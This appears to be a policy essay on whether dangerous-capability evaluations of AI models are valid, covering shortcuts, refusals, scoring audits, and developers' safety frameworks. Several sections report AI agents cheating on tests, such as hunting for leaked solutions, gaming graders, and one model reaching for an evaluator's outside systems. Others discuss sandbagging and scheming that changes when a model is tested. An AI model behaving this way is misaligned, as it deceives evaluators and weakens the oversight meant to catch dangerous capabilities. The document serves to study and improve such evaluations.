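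Suppose a model scores 70% on the shared tasks and 50% on the holdout set. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap suggests the model has seen some of the shared tasks. But if the longest answer tends to be correct in both sets, choosing it raises both scores, and comparing them won't reveal this shortcut.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed the broadest guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The network tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, inspect test items by hand where possible, and check automated graders against human judgments. It also warns that models may take "unintended shortcuts", and gives examples of agents that search for answers online, disable failing tests or open solution files. It doesn't suggest rerunning a test with the question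 hidden.

The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, build a test, or evaluate agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution, the federal industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to explain why their measure captures what they claim it does and to disclose how far people checked the automated scores. ISED also distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. A choices-only score would be easy to share with the public because it is a single number that reveals none of the questions.

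| Guidance | Ablation baseline | Contamination or leaks | Scoring audit | Independence and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Main subject |
| SecureBio's additional practices | Not mentioned | Holdout sets, canary strings, searches for leaks | Not mentioned | Separate public reports and corrections |
| International network | Not mentioned | Private test items, limits on internet access | Human checks of automated graders, transcript review | Not mentioned |
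| Canadian guidance | Not mentioned | Held-back test data | Disclosure of human checks | Disclosure of ties to developers |

### Why careful elicitation can miss a shortcut

The network recommends splitting test items three ways, and AISI's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments describes the split in more detail. Testers first experiment by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items. They then adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. Finally, they run the chosen version on the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at during tuning.

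Splitting the items into a tuning set and a test set protects against a common mistake. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the same items and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. A prompt that did well by luck on the tuning set will lose that advantage on new items.

If a shortcut works throughout the test, it will still work after the questions are split. On WMDP-Bio, the longest answer is correct 46% of the time, so it would be correct about that often in each of the three sets. A prompt that made the model compare the options more closely might raise its score on the tuning set, and the gain would carry over to the evaluation set because the same cue is there. The tester would rightly conclude that the prompt raises scores on this test, but wouldn't know whether it had helped the model use more of its biology knowledge.

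The split also makes the final score less precise. With 200 items, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final run. A score of 60% on 46 items has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 14 points, compared with 7 points if all 200 were used. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says very large tests don't need such a big tuning set.

The same method would improve a choices-only test, whose result depends heavily on the prompt. A tester could develop the choices-only prompt on the tuning set, putting as much effort into it as into the main prompt, and report the scores from both prompts on the evaluation set.

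### What SecureBio disclosed about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The table includes codes for two SecureBio reports and for CAISI's and AISI's accounts of cheating in their own tests. The GPT-5.5 codes apply to the report's main text. The GPT-5.6 Sol codes apply to SecureBio's public summary, which accompanies a full report with more detail on methods.

| Account | (a) Ablation baseline | (b) Contamination or leak check | (c) Scoring audit | (d) Alternative-condition test | (e) Positive control |
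|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Result reported |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported |
| CAISI on coding and cyber tests | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AISI on cyber tests | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

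SecureBio says it compares holdout and shared scores regularly, so the "not mentioned" codes for contamination may reflect only what it chose to publish.

For GPT-5.5, SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on VCT, averaged over at least ten runs. The margin is so narrow that it probably describes variation between runs on the same 322 questions. ISED recommends an interval for how the model would score on a different set of similar questions, which could be up to 5.5 points either side. SecureBio also charts scores on a text-only subset of VCT, which appears to be a selection of questions that have no images. An ablation baseline would instead remove the images from questions that need them.

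SecureBio came closer to an ablation baseline by accident, when GPT-5.5 refused some tasks in ABLE, the protein-design test. In one task, the model must recommend a design tool for a potentially dangerous purpose. In one run it declined, then listed tools used for protein design in general, several of which were correct answers. On at least three of ABLE's nine tasks, the model's accuracy was higher than the share of runs in which it didn't refuse, so some runs with refusals must have received credit.

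SecureBio reasonably concludes that refusals can still contain useful information. But the same result suggests that a model can pass the tool-selection task by naming well-known tools, without fitting its choice to the purpose. SecureBio could measure how often this happens by asking for a protein-design tool without stating the purpose, and publish the pass rate.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. SecureBio counts refusals as failures in some scores and excludes the refused questions from others. On its test of knowledge about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. That comparison uses fewer than one in ten questions, and the ones Opus 4 answered may have been easier than those it refused. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts.

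SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of the model that OpenAI supplied, the one it planned to launch and a "railfree" version without trained refusals. The launch version refused to design DNA that would evade screening, while the railfree version set a new high score on the task. Testing only the launch version would therefore not have shown what the underlying model could do.

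SecureBio also ran its knowledge tests without Codex, OpenAI's agent software. On World Class Bio, an open-answer test of very rare expertise, the model scored about 68% with or without Codex. SecureBio says this is about nine points above GPT-5.5, which would put GPT-5.5 near 59%. But the pre-release checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2% in April. The released GPT-5.5 may have been better than the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have changed the settings. Either way, the April score would have understated the capability users eventually got.

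### How CAISI and AISI look for cheating

CAISI has published one of the most detailed accounts of agents cheating, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. It divides the cases into solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench.

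In CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to produce an effect, such as making a server stop responding. CAISI describes a run in which GPT-4o ignored the flaw and kept sending the server random data until it went down, and the scoring program recorded a pass.

Even at 4.8%, cheating can inflate a model's score substantially if it is concentrated in a few tasks. CAISI's results cover 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few. A model that passed three tasks by cheating, and couldn't have solved them otherwise, would gain 20 percentage points.

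On Cybench, agents found published solutions online, and CAISI discovered that some had read a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model also tried to guess a flag from clues in at least one task's description, but no guess worked. This is useful evidence that the descriptions don't give the flags away, although a run without the target would test this properly.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to search them for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the models get a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and can also flag any unintended solution. The models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. People then confirmed every successful case of cheating, but the tool may have missed others, so the reported percentages are lower bounds.

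CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows only package installation and approved websites in cyber tests. It had previously run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. Readers could therefore have compared two published scores on that benchmark without knowing that they were produced under different conditions.

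AISI, by contrast, says it deliberately enabled internet access in one cyber evaluation because a human attacker would have it, and also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. This realistically measures what a model could do to a real target, but makes it harder to rule out leaked solutions. When AISI and CAISI test a model together, as they did for Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, readers need to know which internet policy applied.

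AISI relies on reading transcripts. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests. There were five models, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a reviewer has to look at what the model did.

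AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. This is a stronger assurance than most system cards give. It would be stronger still if each report included the number of passes that reviewers rejected.

The review is relevant to AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to attack in many steps. The model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 in May. If the reviewers were right that the completions were genuine, even one shows that the model can complete the range. The evidence that the later checkpoint was better is much weaker. If the nine successes were distributed at random across the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would occur 37% of the time.

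AISI also describes a cyber task that it had accidentally made impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. A reference solution would have exposed the fault before the model saw the task.

AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires a positive control, meaning that people who build a test must show that a leading model or a human can complete at least one sample, or one in each category. This is a sensible minimum, but other samples could still be broken. Transcripts can reveal some of the remaining faults. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and faulty tool use.

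### Limits on evaluators' independence

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it couldn't see their full reasoning. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether further training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

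Developers can also influence what an evaluator publishes. SecureBio shows them its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information for removal. Under its principles, developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio must state whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These are good rules, but an evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model after publishing a harsh report.

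Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and refuses funding that depends on the results. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This would make each evaluator less dependent on the company it is testing, though still dependent on the industry.

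These limits matter less for ablation baselines than for most other checks. Anyone who has the questions and can prompt the model can run a baseline by removing part of each question, whereas only the developer, or someone it gives access, can search the training data for test questions. Ten runs of VCT without the questions would take 3,220 more answers, a small addition to an assessment that already includes ten full runs.

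The organisation that holds the VCT questions also wrote them, and there is a strong case for this arrangement. Writing questions about practical problems in virology takes people who have worked in virology laboratories, and three of SecureBio's PhD-level experts on the GPT-5.5 assessment had 36 years of such experience between them. Unlike an evaluator using a public benchmark, an organisation that controls its own test can also keep items private, hold some back entirely and notice when others leak.

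SecureBio's stake in VCT's reputation is a concern because SecureBio decides whether to publish a choices-only score, and a high one would embarrass it. Keeping the test private protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from running the check themselves. However, SecureBio has shown that it will revise its own work, since it published a harder answer format for VCT and promises corrections to its reports.

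The field is also small enough that the same organisations run the tests and write the rules for reporting them. SecureBio and METR helped develop AEF-1, and members of their staff co-wrote the STREAM standard that McCaslin and colleagues published. Their practical experience improves the standards, but evaluators who have never needed a particular check may not think to require it.

SecureBio could address much of this concern by sharing VCT in confidence with an institute such as AISI or CAISI. The institute would run it with the questions and images removed, and publish the scores whatever they were.

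## When would a failed check change a release decision?

Whether a failed check should change a release decision depends mostly on whether the error raised or lowered the score. Shortcuts raise scores, while refusals, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and broken scoring lower them. When a developer releases a model because it scored low, shortcuts are therefore of little concern, but anything that lowered the score is a serious problem.

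*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A multiple-choice test that a model can pass by picking the longest answer is unsound, while a test whose grader rejects correct answers is incomplete. An unsound test can still support a rule-out claim, because a model that fails even with shortcuts available probably lacks the skill. An incomplete test gives much weaker support, because the model may have had the skill and failed anyway. Even a complete test will understate the skill of a model that refuses to answer.

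All this assumes that the dangerous task requires the tested skill. If an attacker could do the task without it, a low score wouldn't rule out the danger, however well the developer built the test.

Capability tests already tend to underestimate what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that must produce a number the model won't exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A shortcut that inflates the score leaves that upper bound intact, but a refusal can push the score below what the model is able to do.

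Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same logic to models that behave differently in tests and in use. In their invented example, a developer will accept a model that schemes in at most 10% of cases, and measures a rate of 5%. If the model schemes more often in the test than in ordinary use, it is within the limit. If the test instead suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and the developer has cleared a model that should have failed.

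### Four cases at one threshold

Suppose a developer runs a 200-question test of laboratory troubleshooting with a threshold of 60%. A score below 60% supports a rule-out claim, and a score of 60% or more leads the developer to add safeguards. The table gives four invented results. The corrected score is what the model would have got on a test without the fault. The developer doesn't know this score at first.

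| | Score below 60% | Score of 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts inflate the score | Reported 52%, corrected 41%. The rule-out claim is right. Release as planned, and repair the test before using it on a stronger model. | Reported 68%, corrected 55%. The developer may be restricting the model needlessly. Keep the safeguards until a repaired test gives a lower score. |
| Another fault deflates the score | Reported 52%, corrected 66%. This is a false all-clear. Withdraw the rule-out claim, fix the fault and retest before release. | Reported 68%, corrected 80%. The model needs its safeguards. Keep them, and check whether it has also reached the next threshold. |

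In the top-left cell, the model got 104 questions right, 22 of them through shortcuts. Removing those 22 lowers its dangerous-capability score, which strengthens the case for release. In this case, a failed ablation baseline is a reason to repair the test but not to delay the release.

The problem in the top-right cell is cost and access, since biologists with legitimate work may lose help they could safely have had. But a failed baseline doesn't justify dropping the safeguards on its own, because some of the doubtful points may reflect real capability. Developers also have a commercial reason to look hard for shortcuts when a score is inconveniently high and to leave low scores unexamined. A developer who uses an ablation baseline to argue for looser restrictions should therefore have to show that the repaired test can still detect the capability.

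Only the bottom-left cell describes a dangerous model released as a safe one, and ordinary testing choices can produce that outcome. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. On the same subset of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in METR's, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. Counting several attempts is reasonable if a user can tell which one worked. These models are old, but with errors of that size, almost any score that suggests a model is safe could be wrong.

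Many tests have both kinds of fault, and correcting only one can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model with 104 correct answers, 22 of them through shortcuts, also refused 40 questions that it could have answered. Its corrected score would be 122 out of 200, or 61%. A developer who ran only an ablation baseline might lower the estimate from 52% to 41% and feel more confident in the rule-out claim, even though the model was over the threshold.

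An ablation baseline mainly guards against needless restriction, while a positive control guards against a false all-clear. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), which proposes an audit for claims that an AI system has acquired a capability, illustrates the role of the positive control. The audited system scored low, and the paper relies on the positive control, not that low score, to show that the audit can tell whether a system has acquired a capability.

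Running a model known to be capable through the same prompts and tools checks more of the set-up than running a reference solution, but neither positive control shows whether the model under test did its best. Testers can count open refusals, but hidden underperformance is much harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers can cause it by accident, for example with training that removes only explicit refusals. It also reports that a team trying to identify the underperforming models initially misjudged all but one.

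### Trying the argument on real scores

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then considered two hypothetical limits on acceptable scores, 60% and 80%. The two OpenAI models would exceed the 60% limit, but no model would exceed the 80% limit.

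Six open models lost 8 to 10 points on WMDP-Bio when scored only on the items without known shortcuts. A correction of that size would leave o1 and GPT-4o at or above 60%, so it probably wouldn't change the verdict on either. An error in the other direction could matter more, because a score five points too low would be enough to hide that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached the limit. Refusals are an unlikely cause, since the models hardly ever refused these questions, but weak prompting could have lowered its score by that much.

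Bowen and colleagues recommend treating such results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. A margin of 10 points below the 60% limit would have flagged Claude 3.5 Sonnet for further testing. The choice between a 60% and an 80% limit affects more models than either correction, so developers who report an ablation baseline still need to justify their threshold.

### When shortcuts do threaten safety

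Shortcuts usually raise scores, but a model that tends to pick the longest answer loses points when that answer is wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports slightly lower accuracy on items flagged for shortcuts, but much higher accuracy on items that models could answer from the choices alone. Neither comparison shows how the models would have done on the same items without the giveaways. The mathematics comparison by Chandak and colleagues is more direct evidence that shortcuts usually raise scores, because 85% of the multiple-choice grading errors were undeserved passes.

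Even when shortcuts only add points, they can threaten safety if the developer is comparing scores instead of measuring one against a fixed threshold.

Developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, as Anthropic partly did when it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Shortcuts can hide progress between models because both gain the same points from them. For example, if two models each get 45% of a 200-question test right through shortcuts, and the newer one raises accuracy on the remaining questions from 35% to 45%, the overall score rises from 64.3% to 69.8%. That 5.5-point gain is well within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 9 points if the tester treats the two runs as independent. The developer would report no clear change, although the model had improved by 10 points on the questions that required skill.

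The tie between o1 and o3 on the easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test may be a real case of this. Chandak and colleagues found something similar when they removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and kept only questions with one clear answer. Scores fell by more than 20% across models, the best models reached only about 60%, and some models changed rank. A test that had looked nearly saturated could again separate strong models from weaker ones.

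*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes how to make an old test harder while keeping exact grading. The method mixes each question's options with plausible answers to neighbouring questions about the same material. A developer who argues that a new model is safe because it is no better than the last one could rerun both models on the harder test.

People and models may exploit answer options differently, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose experts score 70% on a multiple-choice test and 50% when they have to write their own answers, while a model scores 64% and 58%. The model falls below the experts on the multiple-choice test but above them on the written one. Because the experts gained more from the options, the multiple-choice result would wrongly reassure the developer. If the model had gained more, the format would have made the developer too cautious. Choices-only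 scores for both the experts and the model would help show which gained more from the options.

Grading experts and the model on different questions can have the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose, for example, whether experts were graded only on questions in their own field. Experts should do better on those questions than on the whole test, so a model graded on the whole test will look weaker by comparison.

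**Tests of whether training removed dangerous knowledge.** Some developers filter a model's training data, or retrain the model afterwards, so that it lacks hazardous knowledge. They then use its test score to judge how much of that knowledge remains. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, 80 through knowledge and 60 through shortcuts, and answers 85 correctly after the treatment. The treatment may have removed the knowledge behind 55 answers and left the shortcuts alone. Or it may have made the model worse at comparing answer options, which removed 55 shortcut answers but none of the hazardous knowledge. The score is 42.5% in both cases.

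Choices-only scores from before and after would help to separate these cases, though knowledge can also contribute to those scores, as the filtered models' results on WMDP-Bio suggested. The stakes are highest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall. Even a genuine drop in what the model reveals may not last. McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to retrieve knowledge that a developer believes it has removed.

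### If the safeguards are already on

A developer might reply that these checks are redundant because it applies safeguards as a precaution, as is now common for biology. In a follow-up post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They therefore relied on safeguards to keep extremists from misusing or stealing the models. The Singapore Consensus adds that some developers can no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either.

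The reply is correct for a threshold that the developer already treats as reached. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so a poor result on an ablation baseline for a CB-1 test would not have been a reason to add safeguards. The important question at that level is whether the safeguards work.

Safeguard tests can also understate risk. Bowen and colleagues turned WMDP-Chem questions into 39 open-ended dangerous requests and found that GPT-4o complied with about half, compared with 10–15% for the other three models. These rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could get, because outsiders may find jailbreaks that testers missed. A developer that tests its safeguards with weak attacks can wrongly conclude that a model is safe to release, even if it measured the model's capabilities correctly.

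The reply fails for the next threshold. "Extremists but not states" is partly a claim about what the model can't do, and so is Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2. If that judgment is wrong, the developer may have chosen safeguards too weak for the model's real capability. Stein-Perlman thought at the time that the companies were not on track to protect future models from theft by states, which is much harder than stopping extremists.

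As a further precaution, a developer could treat the next threshold as reached too. That is sometimes the right decision, but each step is more burdensome than the last, and at the highest thresholds it may mean not releasing the model. A developer that wants to release the model will eventually have to claim that it is below some threshold.

By then, its older tests may be of little use. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that one of its biology benchmarks was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the relevant threshold. This was the right response, but Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic did not repeat the warning for Claude 4. There is less evidence that a capable system would pass the newer tests that replace saturated ones, so a developer needs positive controls more as it moves up the thresholds.

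### Many tests with one flaw

Developers can also reply, correctly, that no single test decides a release, which is a good reason not to overreact to one bad result. But using several tests gives less protection if they share a flaw. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss it 0.8% of the time. If one common fault causes all the misses, all three will miss it 20% of the time, the same as one test alone.

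The version of the model tested is an obvious possible source of error across many evaluations. Redwood Research notes that developers find it convenient to prompt a single helpful-only model because they can use it to evaluate many capabilities. If that model is less capable than the released one, all of its scores will be too low. McCaslin and colleagues see signs of this in OpenAI's report on o1, where the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two biological and chemical tests. They suggest that helpful-only training may have made the model worse.

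Tests may also share prompts, time limits or a rule that counts only the first attempt. McCaslin and colleagues' standard lets a developer describe its usual elicitation methods once to cover all its biological and chemical tests. This saves time and also shows readers which tests would fail together if those methods were poor.

A shortcut shared across tests is less of a threat to a rule-out claim. Google supported its judgment that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities with results from six multiple-choice tests and a mention of red-teaming. Shortcuts could have inflated all six scores, so six high scores would not be six independent signs of danger. If all six had been low, the shared format would have been a much smaller worry than shared prompts.

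Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 does fairly well by this standard. Expert ratings and automated prediction tests don't share a grader or an answer format, so one broken scoring program couldn't have lowered both. But both could still be too low if the model held back on biology whenever it recognised a test.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar biology tasks and then rerunning one of the tests would provide some evidence of whether the model had underperformed. If the score rose far more than a little practice could explain, the developer should suspect the other low scores too. If the score didn't change, that would be only mildly reassuring, because Redwood Research warns that fine-tuning removes underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks.

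## What do safety frameworks and laws require now?

Whether a developer must run any of these checks depends on its own safety framework and on a few recent laws. These may include two kinds of testing duty. An elicitation duty requires the tester to bring out everything the model can do, for example by removing refusals and supplying good tools. A validity duty requires the tester to ensure that the score reflects that ability. A developer could elicit a model thoroughly by trying fifty prompts and still get an invalid score because the answer key was faulty.

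Ablation baselines, scoring audits and positive controls all support the validity of an evaluation. OpenAI's framework is much more specific about elicitation than about validity, and Anthropic's current framework has no explicit requirement for either.

### The validity clause Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a clear duty to check that its tests were valid. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had to meet several criteria before concluding that a model was far enough below a threshold. Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and Anthropic had to explain the results and check that they were "attributable to the model's capabilities rather than issues with the test design".

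Anthropic had to meet this criterion to rule a capability out, so it would mainly have caught faults that make a model look weak, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. A positive control would have been the natural way to meet it. An ablation baseline would have been relevant when Anthropic compared a new model with an older one, since shortcuts can hide the newer model's progress.

A separate criterion for elicitation required Anthropic to test models without safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities, and to consider the agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

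If Anthropic couldn't meet the criteria, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which meant applying stronger safeguards and checking that the model didn't need the next level. This was the right default, because a low score from a doubtful test would have led to more caution.

The clause left Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and it didn't require them to publish the checks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, issued in the month version 2.2 took effect, still included none of the 33 questions in the company's private bioweapons test.

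Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, has no criterion on test design or elicitation. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning about overall risk. Before publication, it asks its staff to look for "potential methodological weaknesses" and missing evidence. Someone might point out a shortcut at this stage, but nobody has to look for one, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the feedback.

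Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It had already made its requirements less specific in October 2024, when it dropped a rule about how much computing power to spend on elicitation, saying that new research can make specific methods outdated.

That objection is fair against rules that name a method. A rule requiring choices-only tests, for example, would be useless for a hacking task. But the clause in version 2.2 required a trustworthy result without naming a method, so it would have applied equally well to tests nobody had invented yet.

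Explicit duties also help a company notice its own failures. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) still lists shortcomings from its first year under the policy, including evaluations that lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low, but it began tracking such gaps systematically. It has no comparable validity criterion to check itself against if a test turns out to contain a shortcut.

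### Who could ask Anthropic for a shortcut check?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to choose external reviewers who know how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead. The reviewers judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and they can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. A reviewer could therefore ask for a choices-only score, which measures how well the model does when it sees the answer choices but not the question. Anthropic would not have to supply the score, but the reviewer could tell the public if Anthropic refused.

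Such a review is required in only two cases. The first is when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The second is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, requests a review. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers, so that model alone would not have met the first condition. Anthropic says it is working towards reviewing its reports more routinely.

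Anthropic also commissions a third-party compliance review about once a year, but it covers the policy's main procedures and "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late, but would not be asked to judge whether a virology test measures knowledge of virology.

The policy's strictest language about evidence concerns models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation also addresses deception by a model more directly than it addresses ordinary faults in a test.

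### OpenAI's promises about its tests

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it invests in evaluations meant to give "high precision and high recall" indications that a model has reached a threshold.

Suppose OpenAI tested 40 models, 10 of which had a dangerous capability. Its test flagged 12 models, nine of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall is the share of capable models that the test flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Shortcuts lower precision by causing false alarms. Refusals and broken graders lower recall by making the test miss capable models.

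OpenAI's goal covers errors in both directions, which is a strength. But calculating precision or recall requires a set of models whose true abilities the tester already knows, and such a set may not exist for a new and dangerous capability. OpenAI also describes investing in better tests but does not commit to a minimum for either measure.

OpenAI's elicitation duties are more concrete. It tests the highest-capability settings with the best available scaffolding. It also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which it may have to make separately. If it plans to release a model's weights, it should consider what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning them. An assessor could check most of these duties by looking at the settings and counting refusals.

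OpenAI still treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but readers can't tell from it how far above the measured score the true capability might be.

**How a failed check would reach the decision.** OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results, along with anything that should affect their interpretation, for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group can consider the "methodological robustness of evaluation results", so a failed ablation baseline would be relevant to its review.

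The group can also order a "deep dive", which can be expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or any other activity it requests, so it could demand an ablation baseline or a positive control. The framework does not give outside auditors this power.

But the group does not have to order a deep dive. If all the automated test results are below their indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. This allows OpenAI to skip further checks when a mistake would be most dangerous, because falsely low scores could end the investigation.

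The framework does address unreliable scores caused by sandbagging, for which OpenAI suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra, so it would struggle to show that an elicitation method had worked.

The framework's entry on sandbagging doesn't explain how to calculate the upper bound. Astra's score on WMDP questions fell by about 16 points when OpenAI told it to underperform. A cautious assessor might add at least that much to a suspicious score on a similar test, although a model could underperform by more.

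*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That version appears to be the latest it has published.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument about risk supported by evidence. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

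OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

A safety case would be a good place for a validity check. If a developer argues that a model can't help with a weapon because it failed a certain test, the argument needs a step showing that a capable model would have passed, which a reviewer can then challenge. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases currently cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They would need a section on capability tests to serve this purpose.

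### What California can enforce

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an ablation baseline, so a regulator's best argument for one would be that the developer had promised it.

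This gives lawyers advising a company on its framework good reason to prefer vague promises. A developer that promised an ablation baseline for every gating test could break the law by missing one, but it would be much harder to catch if it had promised only "science-backed" evaluations.

OpenAI's framework under the California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The company's separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, includes practices that go beyond the law.

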